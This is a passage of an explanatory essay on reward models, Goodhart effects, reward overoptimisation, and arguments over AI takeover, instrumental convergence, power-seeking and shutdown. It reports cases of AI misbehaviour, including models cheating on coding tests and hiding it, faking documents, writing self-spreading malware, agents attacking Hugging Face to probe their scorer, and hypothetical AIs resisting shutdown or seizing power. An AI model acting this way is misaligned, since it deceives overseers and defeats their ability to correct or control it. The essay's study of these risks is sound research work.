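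Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using 1.8 million choices that 12,515 volunteers had made on a website about which of two things they rank higher. Two reward models typically ordered about 78% of pairs of items the same way, and a reward model and the volunteers about 65%, where chance would give 50%. (The published rank correlations are 0.55 and 0.29.) The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was about 320th out of more than 7,000. Five models scored "Unconditional love" highest, one "Sports bra", and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The volunteers weren't a representative sample and saw pictures with the items, so some difference between their rankings and the models' is unsurprising, but this doesn't explain the differences among the models.

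Changing "greatest" to "worst" in the question only partly reversed the ranking, though it should reverse it fully if the score measures how good a thing is. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". With "greatest" in the question, scores separated mildly positive words from very positive ones more sharply than they separated negative words from each other. With "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but in only five of the ten models. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking human raters which answer is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less able to distinguish among bad answers.

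The low scores for identity groups are the most worrying result. "Homosexuals" was among the lowest-scoring answers in the Llama-based model, and "blacks" in the Gemma-based one. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th, but the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues think that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers that reward models learn from. Their search over longer strings is consistent with this, because "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, which suggests that the word itself lowers the score, whatever the answer means. A policy trained on such scores could learn to avoid mentioning these groups.

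There are too many long answers to score them all, so an algorithm searched for high-scoring ones by repeatedly swapping one token for another that raised the score. In the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" scored 4.6 alone and 9.0 with asterisks for bold type. When allowed more tokens, the search produced ungrammatical strings of compliments, formatting marks and emoji. A person would probably recognise the sentiment but wouldn't choose the result as the best possible answer. The algorithm can miss higher-scoring strings, so the true maximum may be stranger.

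These searches find text that a reward model scores highly, but a chatbot trained with that reward model won't always write such text. Training starts from a model that writes fluent sentences and usually penalises large departures from how that model writes, so the chatbot may never produce a string of formatting marks, even one that would score highly.

### What the base model contributes

The difference between "love" and "freedom" comes from the choice of base model, which developers may not think of as a choice of values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the test with 54 versions of the question and two lists of words that psychologists use. One list concerns "agency" (success, ability, freedom) and the other "communion" (love, family, friendship). As answers to the positive questions, Llama-based reward models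 ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did.

The researchers then looked for the same difference in the original language models, before anyone had turned them into reward models. In theory, fine-tuning a model on a reward multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for an answer can therefore serve as the reward that would turn one model into the other:

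implied reward ∝ log(probability under Llama / probability under Gemma)

Very rare tokens can produce huge ratios by chance, so the researchers weighted each result by the token's average probability in the two models. "Freedom" ranked first among more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

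Finally, they trained new reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. The gap was widest early on, and with about 77,000 comparisons it stopped narrowing a third of the way through training. With more than about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, the difference between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared, but reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000. The preference data therefore doesn't fully determine the learned function, and someone who inspected only the data would miss part of what the function ranks highest.

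### The best of a thousand

Errors in a learned reward function become more serious when someone selects for high scores. This is the idea behind Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In the simplest case, an option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and both come from normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy score then has a variance of 2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 averages about 3.24, so the best of 1,000 options scores about 3.24 × √2 = 4.6 on the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for its true value, which for averages of 0 is

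expected true value = proxy score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

The fraction here is one half, so the chosen option is worth about 2.3, and the other 2.3 points of its score are error. Selecting directly on true value would give an option worth 3.24.

Selecting on the proxy is still worthwhile in this case, since a random option is worth 0 on average. Selecting from more options keeps helping, and the top-scoring option out of a million is worth about 3.4. Noisier proxies help less. If the error has a variance of 4, the top-scoring option out of 1,000 scores 7.2 but is worth only 1.4.

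### Errors with heavier tails

The outcome changes if extreme errors are more common than extreme values. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of very large numbers falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the true value is still normal, but the error has a heavy tail and exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. The chance of an error above 10 is then one in 1,000, while the chance of a true value above 5 is about one in 3.5 million. An option that scores above 10 almost certainly has a large error and an ordinary value.

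| Options that score above | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 5 | about 0.3 |
| 100 | about 50 | about 0.03 |

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version. If value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then as the required score rises, the average true value of the options that meet it eventually falls back to the average for all options.

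They also show that penalising a policy for moving away from the original model may not help. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure that de Blanc used to compare two ontologies. In the example above, a policy could raise the chance of errors over 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 1,000. This adds at least 1 to the average score, with a divergence of about 0.013. Raising the chance of errors over 1,000,000 to one in a million adds as much, with a divergence of about 0.00003. A policy can therefore get a high average score with almost no penalty and no gain in true value. The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them.

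Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 answers from a chat model scores that were close to normally distributed, though its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one they found was so improbable that a chat model producing it 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 from its original version, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. They therefore found no sign of the catastrophic case in either model, although no search can cover more than a tiny part of all possible strings.

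### When more optimisation makes answers worse

With light-tailed, independent errors, more optimisation should always find better answers. In experiments, true quality rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them:

1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs.
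2. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those choices.
3. They optimised against each proxy, either by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, or by reinforcement learning.
4. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell. Two formulas describe the gold score, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one:

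- **Best of n:** gold score = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how much optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β sets how much it lowers the score later. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. For the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1.0 with the best of about 150 answers and fall to 0.66 with the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

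Larger proxies trained on more comparisons were more reliable, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not widen the gap between its proxy and gold scores.

The same problem occurs in direct alignment methods, which adjust a policy to human comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

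Both studies used a model in place of people, so neither could detect errors that the model shares with the people it imitates. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for policies that can. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, apparently to find out how their scorer worked, came much closer to deliberate manipulation. The curves are therefore a poor guide to when optimisation will backfire in current systems.

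Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score, which independent noise can't explain, to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after extra length has stopped helping.

Kwa and colleagues likewise conclude that errors in reward models depend on true value. In one of their examples, true value is normally distributed with variance 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with variance 4, and all other options have no error. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true value, and neither true value nor error has a heavy tail. But nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre options with large errors, because true values that high are much rarer than errors that large. Kwa and colleagues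 state that the average true value of the selected options tends to 0 as the required score rises. A direct calculation gives 1, but in either case raising the required score eventually stops improving the average true value.

### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can also fail because it omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of attributes and assume the following:

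- People want more of every attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so lowering any one of them always makes room to raise another.
- The agent's objective increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
- The agent pushes its objective as high as it can go.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0. Utility starts at 16. An agent that counts only revenue and engagement increases utility at first, because those two started low. When all four are at 5, utility is 20, the highest possible. But the agent continues until revenue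 and engagement reach about 7.1 and the other two fall to 0. Utility is then 14.1, lower than before the agent started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. They also show that the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough, if and only if, for every utility level, staying above that level limits how extreme each attribute can be.

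Two invented cases show what this means. Let utility be clicks plus well-being. If the only limit is that clicks plus well-being can't exceed 10, an agent can trade one for the other forever without changing the total, so the condition fails. If instead the limit is

e^clicks + e^well-being ≤ 2

then each further gain in clicks costs more well-being than the last, and the condition holds. Raising clicks from 0 to 0.69 lowers well-being from 0 to −5.1. Raising them by another 0.003 lowers it to −8.1. An agent that counts only clicks will make that trade too.

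The assumption about competition is the easiest to doubt. People who enjoy a community may visit it more often, in which case an agent optimising for clicks has a reason to look after them. Real agents also stop before reaching a maximum. The result is most relevant when the omitted attribute is hard to measure and uses up something the objective needs, such as users' time. It also shows that a designer can't judge a proxy by its early results, since the recommender at first did what its designers wanted.

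### Opening up a reward model

Searching for the highest-scoring answers doesn't show why they score highly. In one respect, reward models are easier to examine than other language models. Researchers had to search Gemma's activations for a preference vector, but a reward model's score is already a weighted sum of the numbers in its last internal state. Applying the same weights, w, to what each layer adds to that state splits the score exactly among the layers, apart from a constant.

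*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software for this and applies it to two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In Skywork, the score gap between the better and the worse answer usually reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. The final layers also contributed the largest shares of the score.

But these shares didn't show which parts the score depended on. Nadaf tested this by replacing one component's activations for a good answer with its activations for a bad one and recording the change in score. For one pair of answers in Skywork, the last layer's main component had the largest share, 5.6 points, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the corresponding component in the first layer changed the score by about 30 points. Later layers can compensate for one another, but they all depend on the early ones. Across both models, the size of a component's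 share was not positively correlated, on average, with the effect of replacing it. This comparison used only six pairs of answers, so the exact figures mean little, but it does show that a component can have a large share without having much effect on the score.

Nadaf also checked whether w points in the same direction as six familiar concepts, including confidence, formality and helpfulness. A cosine of 1 would be a perfect match. The best match in Skywork was agreement, at 0.34. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives, no concept exceeded 0.08. One would expect this if the score depended on quantities people have no word for, but six concepts are too few to establish that it does.

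Another approach is to build the reward model out of parts that people can name. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few active features chosen from a very large set. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on states from the middle of a language model, taken at the ends of text sequences.
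2. Discard the later layers, freeze the autoencoder's encoder, and make the score a weighted sum of the active features.
3. Train the remaining layers and the weights on ordinary preference comparisons.
4. Collect passages that activate each feature and have GPT-4o describe what they have in common.

A feature described as harmful advice had a negative weight, and one described as ethical considerations had a positive weight. When the researchers changed the weight of a single safety-related feature, scores for safe answers to safety questions rose, while the distribution of other scores hardly changed. The readable design did not reduce accuracy. Their largest model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model trained from a similar base.

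The feature descriptions are less reliable than the accuracy. For example, the "ethical considerations" feature activates on an ordinary invitation to ask more questions, and a feature described as derogatory and offensive activates on a mild joke about three nationalities in a bar. The weighted sum is exact, but someone who uses these labels to interpret it may misunderstand what raises the score.

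The labels are also least reliable for the text that scores highest. GPT-4o wrote them from passages in an ordinary preference dataset, and optimisation favours text unlike anything in such a dataset. Similarly, the label "starfish" could seem to fit a detector tested only on photographs, with the mismatch appearing only when someone searched for the image that activated it most. Zhang and colleagues report no test in which a policy optimises against their reward model. Such a test could start with a search for strings that activate each heavily weighted feature as strongly as possible, after which people would judge whether the label still fits.

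## Judging whether an unfamiliar goal is dangerous

Searching for the outcome that a learned function scores highest usually turns up something strange, but nobody has been harmed by an image classifier that labels an orange pattern on blue as a starfish. A familiar goal can also be lethal, even one as easy to state as turning the whole planet into paperclips. People who expect disaster from advanced AI often argue from the strangeness of its goals, so they need to explain why strange goals would be dangerous.

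### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, built with anything like current methods. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training selects for behaviour. It leaves a system with many drives that led to the wanted behaviour in training but don't aim at what the developers wanted.
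2. A system with more knowledge and more options will satisfy those drives in forms that training never tested and nobody foresaw.
3. At least one of the drives will be open-ended, so the system can always do slightly better by using more matter and energy.
4. Flourishing people are hardly ever the most efficient way to satisfy such drives, so the forms the system prefers leave no room for people.
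5. A superintelligence will be able to get what it prefers, and people will therefore die.

*IABIED Book Review* recounts how the book illustrates this with an imaginary chatbot called Mink. Mink's owner trains it to delight users so that they will pay higher fees. Mink comes to want something that delighted messages only partly satisfy. Its favourite "conversation" might be a run of nonsense words that resembles a happy user's messages only in the network's internal numbers. No user typed such words during training, so training never discouraged Mink from wanting them. Once it is powerful enough, Mink replaces its users with puppets that produce the nonsense.

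Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't reliably instil any objective, and this worries them more than the risk that developers will write down the wrong one. The agent that learned to run past the coin is a small, real example of the problem, although according to the review, the book doesn't seem to use it.

### Sugar, sweeteners and breeding

The book's main support for the first two premises is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped because sweet foods were rich in energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no calories, and contraception, which separates sex from having children. Someone who knew only what natural selection favoured might have predicted that people would care about descendants above all else, and would have had little chance of predicting sucralose. On this view,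 the gap between what a process selects for and what the resulting creature wants may stay hidden until technology gives the creature new options.

Critics quoted in the review object that natural selection is much less precise than training. It can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, adjusts every weight directly. They think a child learning values is a better comparison. The reviewer answers that training with a reward model also has two stages, since developers first fit the reward model and then use it to train a policy. This answer is weak because the second stage still adjusts all of the policy's weights.

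In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one of the writers of Claude's constitution, reviews the book's argument and points out a further difference between natural selection and AI training. People had no concept of reproductive fitness until recently, so natural selection couldn't have made them care about it as such. Language models, by contrast, acquire concepts of honesty and helpfulness early in training. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it, but he thinks early understanding makes the concept more likely to shape the system's motives.

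Selective breeding may be a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is. Dog breeders choose animals for the behaviour they want, such as tameness, and change their choices if the results are bad. Developers can likewise test a model and retrain it. Most dogs are friendly even in homes and cities very unlike the places where people first bred them. But no breeder has produced an animal cleverer than the breeder. Such an animal might pretend to be tame to pass a test, or find a way to satisfy its desires without doing what it was bred for, as people did with sucralose. The comparison is therefore a reason for optimism about systems that people can still test and correct, but weak evidence about other systems.

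Another argument for the first premise counts goals. Far more goals are bad for people than good for them, so a training process that can't aim precisely will probably land on a bad one. The trouble is that the same reasoning would rule out machine learning altogether. Suppose the training data are three points on the line y = x, at 0, 1 and 2. Every curve of the form

y = x + kx(x − 1)(x − 2)

passes through all three, whatever the value of k. At x = 3 these curves give 3 + 6k, which can be any number. Almost all of them predict badly, yet networks trained on ordinary data often predict well, because training favours some functions over others. Counting the bad goals is therefore no guide to how often training will produce one. Nor does success at prediction show that training favours the goals developers want, as the coin demonstrated.

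### Odd behaviour in language models

A system that wants to help and a system whose other drives happen to coincide with helping will both behave well most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look for evidence in unusual cases. The book's online supplement lists many, under the heading *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They include the following:

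- An early version of Claude Opus 4 faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malicious software.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
- Chatbots encouraged users' delusions, although the same models readily called this harmful when someone asked about it in the abstract.
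- GPT-5 wrote bad prose that other language models judged to be delightful.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them.

These models are no longer current, and it isn't obvious that their behaviour was alien. People also cheat, flatter and make excuses, and critics quoted in the review call such behaviour "distinctly human". Carlsmith adds that when models have sought power or deceived people, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or staying in character. The later attack on Hugging Face also fits his description if the agents mainly wanted to learn how their scorer worked. He also argues that if bad behaviour in new situations counts as evidence that alignment is hard, good behaviour in new situations should count as evidence that it is easier.

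Of the examples on the list, the taste for bad prose is the best evidence of an alien preference, since no ordinary human motive explains it, and it is nearly harmless. The encouragement of delusions did real damage, but its cause is less clear. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves accept that a model six hours into a conversation might lose track of what it would say about the same matter in a new one.

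### Orthogonality

The argument also depends on the assumption that an agent can be extremely capable and still have a bizarre goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended this assumption in 2012 as the orthogonality thesis, the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at finding means to an end, and that skill doesn't determine the end. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not how likely they are.

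A clever agent won't necessarily reject a goal that people find silly. In another part of the supplement, *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If its predictions keep turning out wrong, it has a reason to improve them, because bad predictions get in the way of nearly every goal. But when it examines the goal itself, it finds that wanting giant cheesecakes leads to giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants, so it has no reason to change the goal. Hibbard's proof that an agent won't swap its utility function for an easier one rests on the same reasoning. Reflection could even remove humane traits. An AI with an impulse towards curiosity might replace it with a calculation of what each piece of information is worth, unless it also valued curiosity for its own sake.

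*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the idea that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it afterwards, so the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent that values cheesecakes and compares possible futures by that goal will expect fewer cheesecakes if it changes the goal, so it will usually keep it.

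Another critique is that Bostrom treats a goal as fixed while the agent's intelligence grows, even though a goal is a representation whose meaning depends on the agent's other concepts. For a simple maze agent, "yellow cheese" is little more than a colour and a shape. A far more capable agent would understand the cheese as a digital object in a game that people had made, so its goal would become more complex as its knowledge grew. If it had learned about the world through human language, it would probably also have picked up some of what people associate with words such as "should".

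An agent's own concepts should be distinguished from the descriptions that people use. An observer can apply one description, "gets the yellow cheese", to both agents, and it may predict them equally well even if the clever agent's concept is much richer. The observer's description matters more for safety because it concerns what the agent will bring about. The point about language is stronger, since learning from people probably does make human-like goals more common. But an agent that had absorbed a great deal of human culture could still have a few drives that nobody would recognise.

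### Fragile values

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by almost all human values could still be nearly worthless if one were missing. A superintelligence that shared every human value except novelty might repeat a single best day forever. One that didn't value conscious experience might fill the universe with discoveries and leave nobody to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky no longer expects such a near miss. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says the book relies little on the old thesis because current methods are too crude to come that close. He expects parts of a learned utility function to be roughly right in training but, outside it, to peak far from where developers hoped.

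In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI with billions of preferences would have one for "free people getting what they want" and spare people a billionth of the universe. Preferences interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might alter them first. The preference can also be interpreted in many ways. An AI could grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or decide that all animals count almost equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

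Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong long-term goal would probably lead to a world that people found worthless. But he says nobody has worked out the argument rigorously, and that it seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to the small differences between one person's values and another's. He also names exceptions, including a goal of preventing suffering and one that gives some weight to what others value. The comparison with people is less reassuring than it sounds. Hardly anyone has had the power to remake the world alone, so the fact that people with different values live together peacefully doesn't show what any of them would do with such power.

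### Resources, shutdown and the power-seeking theorems

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an agent with a strange goal would still have a reason to take things from people, because money, computing power and staying switched on help with most goals, even very different ones. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes the idea as the claim that many kinds of agent will find power useful for their goals and will therefore pursue it. But an agent can accept that power would be useful and still not pursue it, for instance because the attempt would set back its goals more than the power would help.

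*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alex Turner and colleagues, formalises the thesis. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a hall that leads to three rooms. It stays wherever it ends up, and only that final state earns a reward. Four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the three rooms and the "off" state in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the highest reward is in one of the rooms, so the best policy avoids switching off. The result is the same for any four different numbers, because it depends only on the hall leading to more outcomes than switching off does.

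The theorems extend this to larger environments with suitable symmetry. They apply to an agent that follows an optimal policy in an environment with finitely many states, each with a reward. For most reward functions, such an agent keeps its options open and avoids being switched off. "Most" here means most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, regardless of how often training produces each one. A developer who deliberately gives the highest reward to switching off on request has picked one of the other six arrangements. The result also depends on rewards being assigned to states. If the function ranks whole histories instead, Shah's construction gives a function for any behaviour that makes that behaviour optimal, including going straight to "off".

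Gaining power isn't always the best move, even within the theorems. Turner and colleagues measure power by the average value an agent could obtain from a state across many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a door leading to three rooms has a power of 3/4, and a door leading to two other rooms has a power of 2/3. Suppose two of the first door's three rooms can also be entered directly from the start. An agent that dislikes delay will then take the first door only if its remaining room is the best of all five, which happens one time in five. It will take the second door two times in five.

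Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which shows that similar tendencies hold for any decision rule based on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. That condition is demanding, and Turner has argued that trained agents needn't pursue their reward. In that case, the theorems would apply only to whatever function over outcomes the agent actually plans with, if it has one.

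None of this shows that an agent would disempower anyone. An agent can keep three rooms available without trying to take over a country. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes that version.

In October 2026, Arepo made a broader attack in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that the term has always been too vague to yield real predictions and that its definition is probably beyond repair. On the best reading Arepo can find, the thesis is a poor model of how AI systems behave. Arepo also counts it among sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, which have rarely come true, and criticises people who used it to interpret the Hugging Face attack.

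The charge that instrumental convergence is incoherent goes too far. *Instrumental convergence*, an older reference article, defines it as the observation that widely different goals can lead to very similar strategies. Its example is a huge machine strung with superconducting cables, which people could recognise as alien technology without knowing what it was for. Turner's theorems are even more exact. One can also reply that general intelligence would be impossible if no skills or resources were useful for many goals. However, the clear claims are weak, and showing that some strategies are useful for many goals is not enough to support a forecast of takeover.

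The events of summer 2026 don't neatly fit a simple version of the thesis either. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe groups of AI agents that acquired resources and internet access, as the thesis would suggest, but also agents that sacrificed themselves. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that models may seek power without a good instrumental reason, because of the characters they learned to play or the habits they acquired through reinforcement learning. A model that is excellent at hacking but bad at judging long plans could carry out dangerous steps in a scheme that had no chance of success. If Taylor is right, a system may be dangerous even if power wouldn't serve its goal.

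The premise about open-ended drives is also uncertain. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that many unintended goals may take developers very little to satisfy. If an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score, developers can give it one. That works only if the AI wants a particular score now, rather than as many high scores as possible for as long as possible.

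### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that current training methods produce alien motives, but he denies that disaster follows. He says the book's argument concerns agents that try to bring about the best long-term future by their own standards. Small errors in such an agent's goal may be fatal, and even an agent with perfect values would probably take over to act on them. Developers can instead aim for AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to resist shutdown or otherwise go "rogue". The important motives then concern the agent's own actions, and Carlsmith expects these to leave more room for error.

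For example, someone who refuses to lie may refuse today even if this will lead them to tell five lies next week. Someone whose goal was to tell as few lies as possible would lie today to prevent those five. A utility function over histories can still describe the person who refuses, but only if it is replaced each day with a new one about that day's lies.

Suppose an AI has learned what Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout training but diverges from it in some other cases. The AI is safe if the two concepts also match in the dangerous situations it meets, or if it merely does something odd where they differ. Image classifiers, for example, reliably recognise new photographs of cats even though their concept of a cat isn't quite a human one. Asking a classifier for the most cat-like image possible would expose the difference much more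 severely, but rejecting a forbidden action is more like recognising a cat than generating that image.

Carlsmith also questions whether an agent with an ambitious drive will act on it. In his account, that depends on how satisfied the agent is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the forbidden methods, how much it dislikes failing, and how much it wants the power. Suppose an agent values the power at 10, its best permitted option at 2, failure at −20, and using the forbidden methods at −4 whether or not they succeed. With an even chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 − 4 = −9, so the agent stays within the rules. With a 99% chance, it is worth 9.9 − 0.2 − 4 = 5.7, so the agent breaks them. It would switch at about 87%, with no change in its goal. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI so dominant that taking over has almost no downside for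 it.

Carlsmith concedes that the less human an AI's motives are, the harder it is to predict how those motives will apply in a new case. That makes it harder to tell whether the AI is faking good behaviour, and harder to be confident that genuine good behaviour will carry over to dangerous situations. He also accepts that companies will want agents that pursue ambitious results over years, and that such agents will press against any rule in their way. An agent that won't lie may find a way to take over without lying. An agent will override a rule it gives too little weight, and may become obsessed with never breaking a rule it gives absolute weight. Carlsmith calls relying on superintelligent systems with strange motives "extremely scary".

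A commenter on *Foom and doom 2* uses disgust as an example. Someone who hates picking up insects may happily pay another person to do it, and might choose to get rid of the disgust if it became a nuisance. An AI could treat its rules in the same way, by building a second AI that doesn't have them. Carlsmith answers that building such a successor is another rogue action, which an AI with good enough motives would also reject. But developers would have to give the AI those motives, and Carlsmith's answer doesn't include a way to do so.

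Yudkowsky and Soares could also reply that a superintelligence will constantly meet situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith thinks developers can avoid this, at least for a while, if they make a system more capable only in settings where it can do no damage, test it again at the new level, and keep training it on the tasks it actually performs. He is right that the book's argument has a gap, since motives that are imperfect somewhere need not lead to catastrophe in the cases that matter. But his reply is strongest for moderately capable systems whose options people control, and weaker for a system that could escape correction.

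### What an assessor should ask

Assessing a particular system rarely requires settling the dispute about superintelligence. Suppose a company uses a language model to draft replies to customers, and testers find that its reward model gives very high scores to a nonsensical phrase. The danger depends first on how strongly anything optimises that score. If the model rarely writes the phrase, software that keeps the highest-scoring of four drafts will rarely send it, but a search through many thousands of drafts would make it common. Further training on the same scores might do so too. The assessor should count every stage of selection, including any planning the model does itself, and ask whether the goal can be fully satisfied or whether a little more always scores higher.

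The relevant inputs are the ones the system will receive in use, which may differ from the test inputs. If a company lets the public type anything, it has to include the inputs that attackers search for. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, skilled people often find text that defeats a new model's rules within hours of its release. The assessor should look hardest at situations in which misbehaviour would succeed, because good behaviour when the system has no other option doesn't show how it would behave if it had one.

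Power includes access to money, passwords, other software and other copies of the system, and the ability to persuade people. If a person reads each reply before it goes out, the drafting model's odd preference can embarrass the company. If the model can also issue refunds and change customer records, the same preference could be expensive. The example of the agent that switches at 87% shows why an assessor should repeat the assessment whenever the system gains a new tool, even if nobody has retrained it. A plan can also do harm along the way even if it cannot succeed, as Taylor argues.

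Finally, the assessor should find out who would notice an error, how soon, and whether they could undo it. A bad reply can be followed by an apology, but deleted backups may be gone for good. The most serious errors can't be tried out in advance, because the only direct way to check whether an AI would turn down a real chance to take control is to give it that chance, as Carlsmith explains in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. An AI with the wrong goal may also have a reason to avoid retraining, so if it can alter its own logs or the process that would retrain it, the assessor shouldn't count either as a safeguard.

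## Choosing an objective that does less harm when it is wrong

Designers can rarely be sure that an objective is right, but they can choose one that does less harm if it is wrong. An agent that is unsure of its goal may let people correct it, and one that optimises less aggressively is less likely to reach outcomes where its utility function is badly wrong. Designers can also retrain an agent's preferences, remove its reasons to resist shutdown, or give it written principles instead of a single utility function.

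### Uncertainty about the goal

In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. Like a value learner, the machine is uncertain which utility function is right, and it learns by watching what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to shutdown. The machine can take an action immediately, switch itself off, which has a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

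Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine waits and the person knows the true value, the person will allow a good action and switch the machine off before a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

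The size of that reason is the gap between waiting and the next-best choice:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

Here U is the action's value to the person. The first term, 6 in the example, is what the machine gains by waiting instead of switching itself off. The second, 4, is what it gains by waiting instead of acting, so Δ is 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person chooses rationally, and is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

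The machine waits because the person's decision provides information about the action's value. If lightning hit the off switch half the time, regardless of that value, waiting would be worth 1 on average and acting would be worth 2, so the machine would do better to act.

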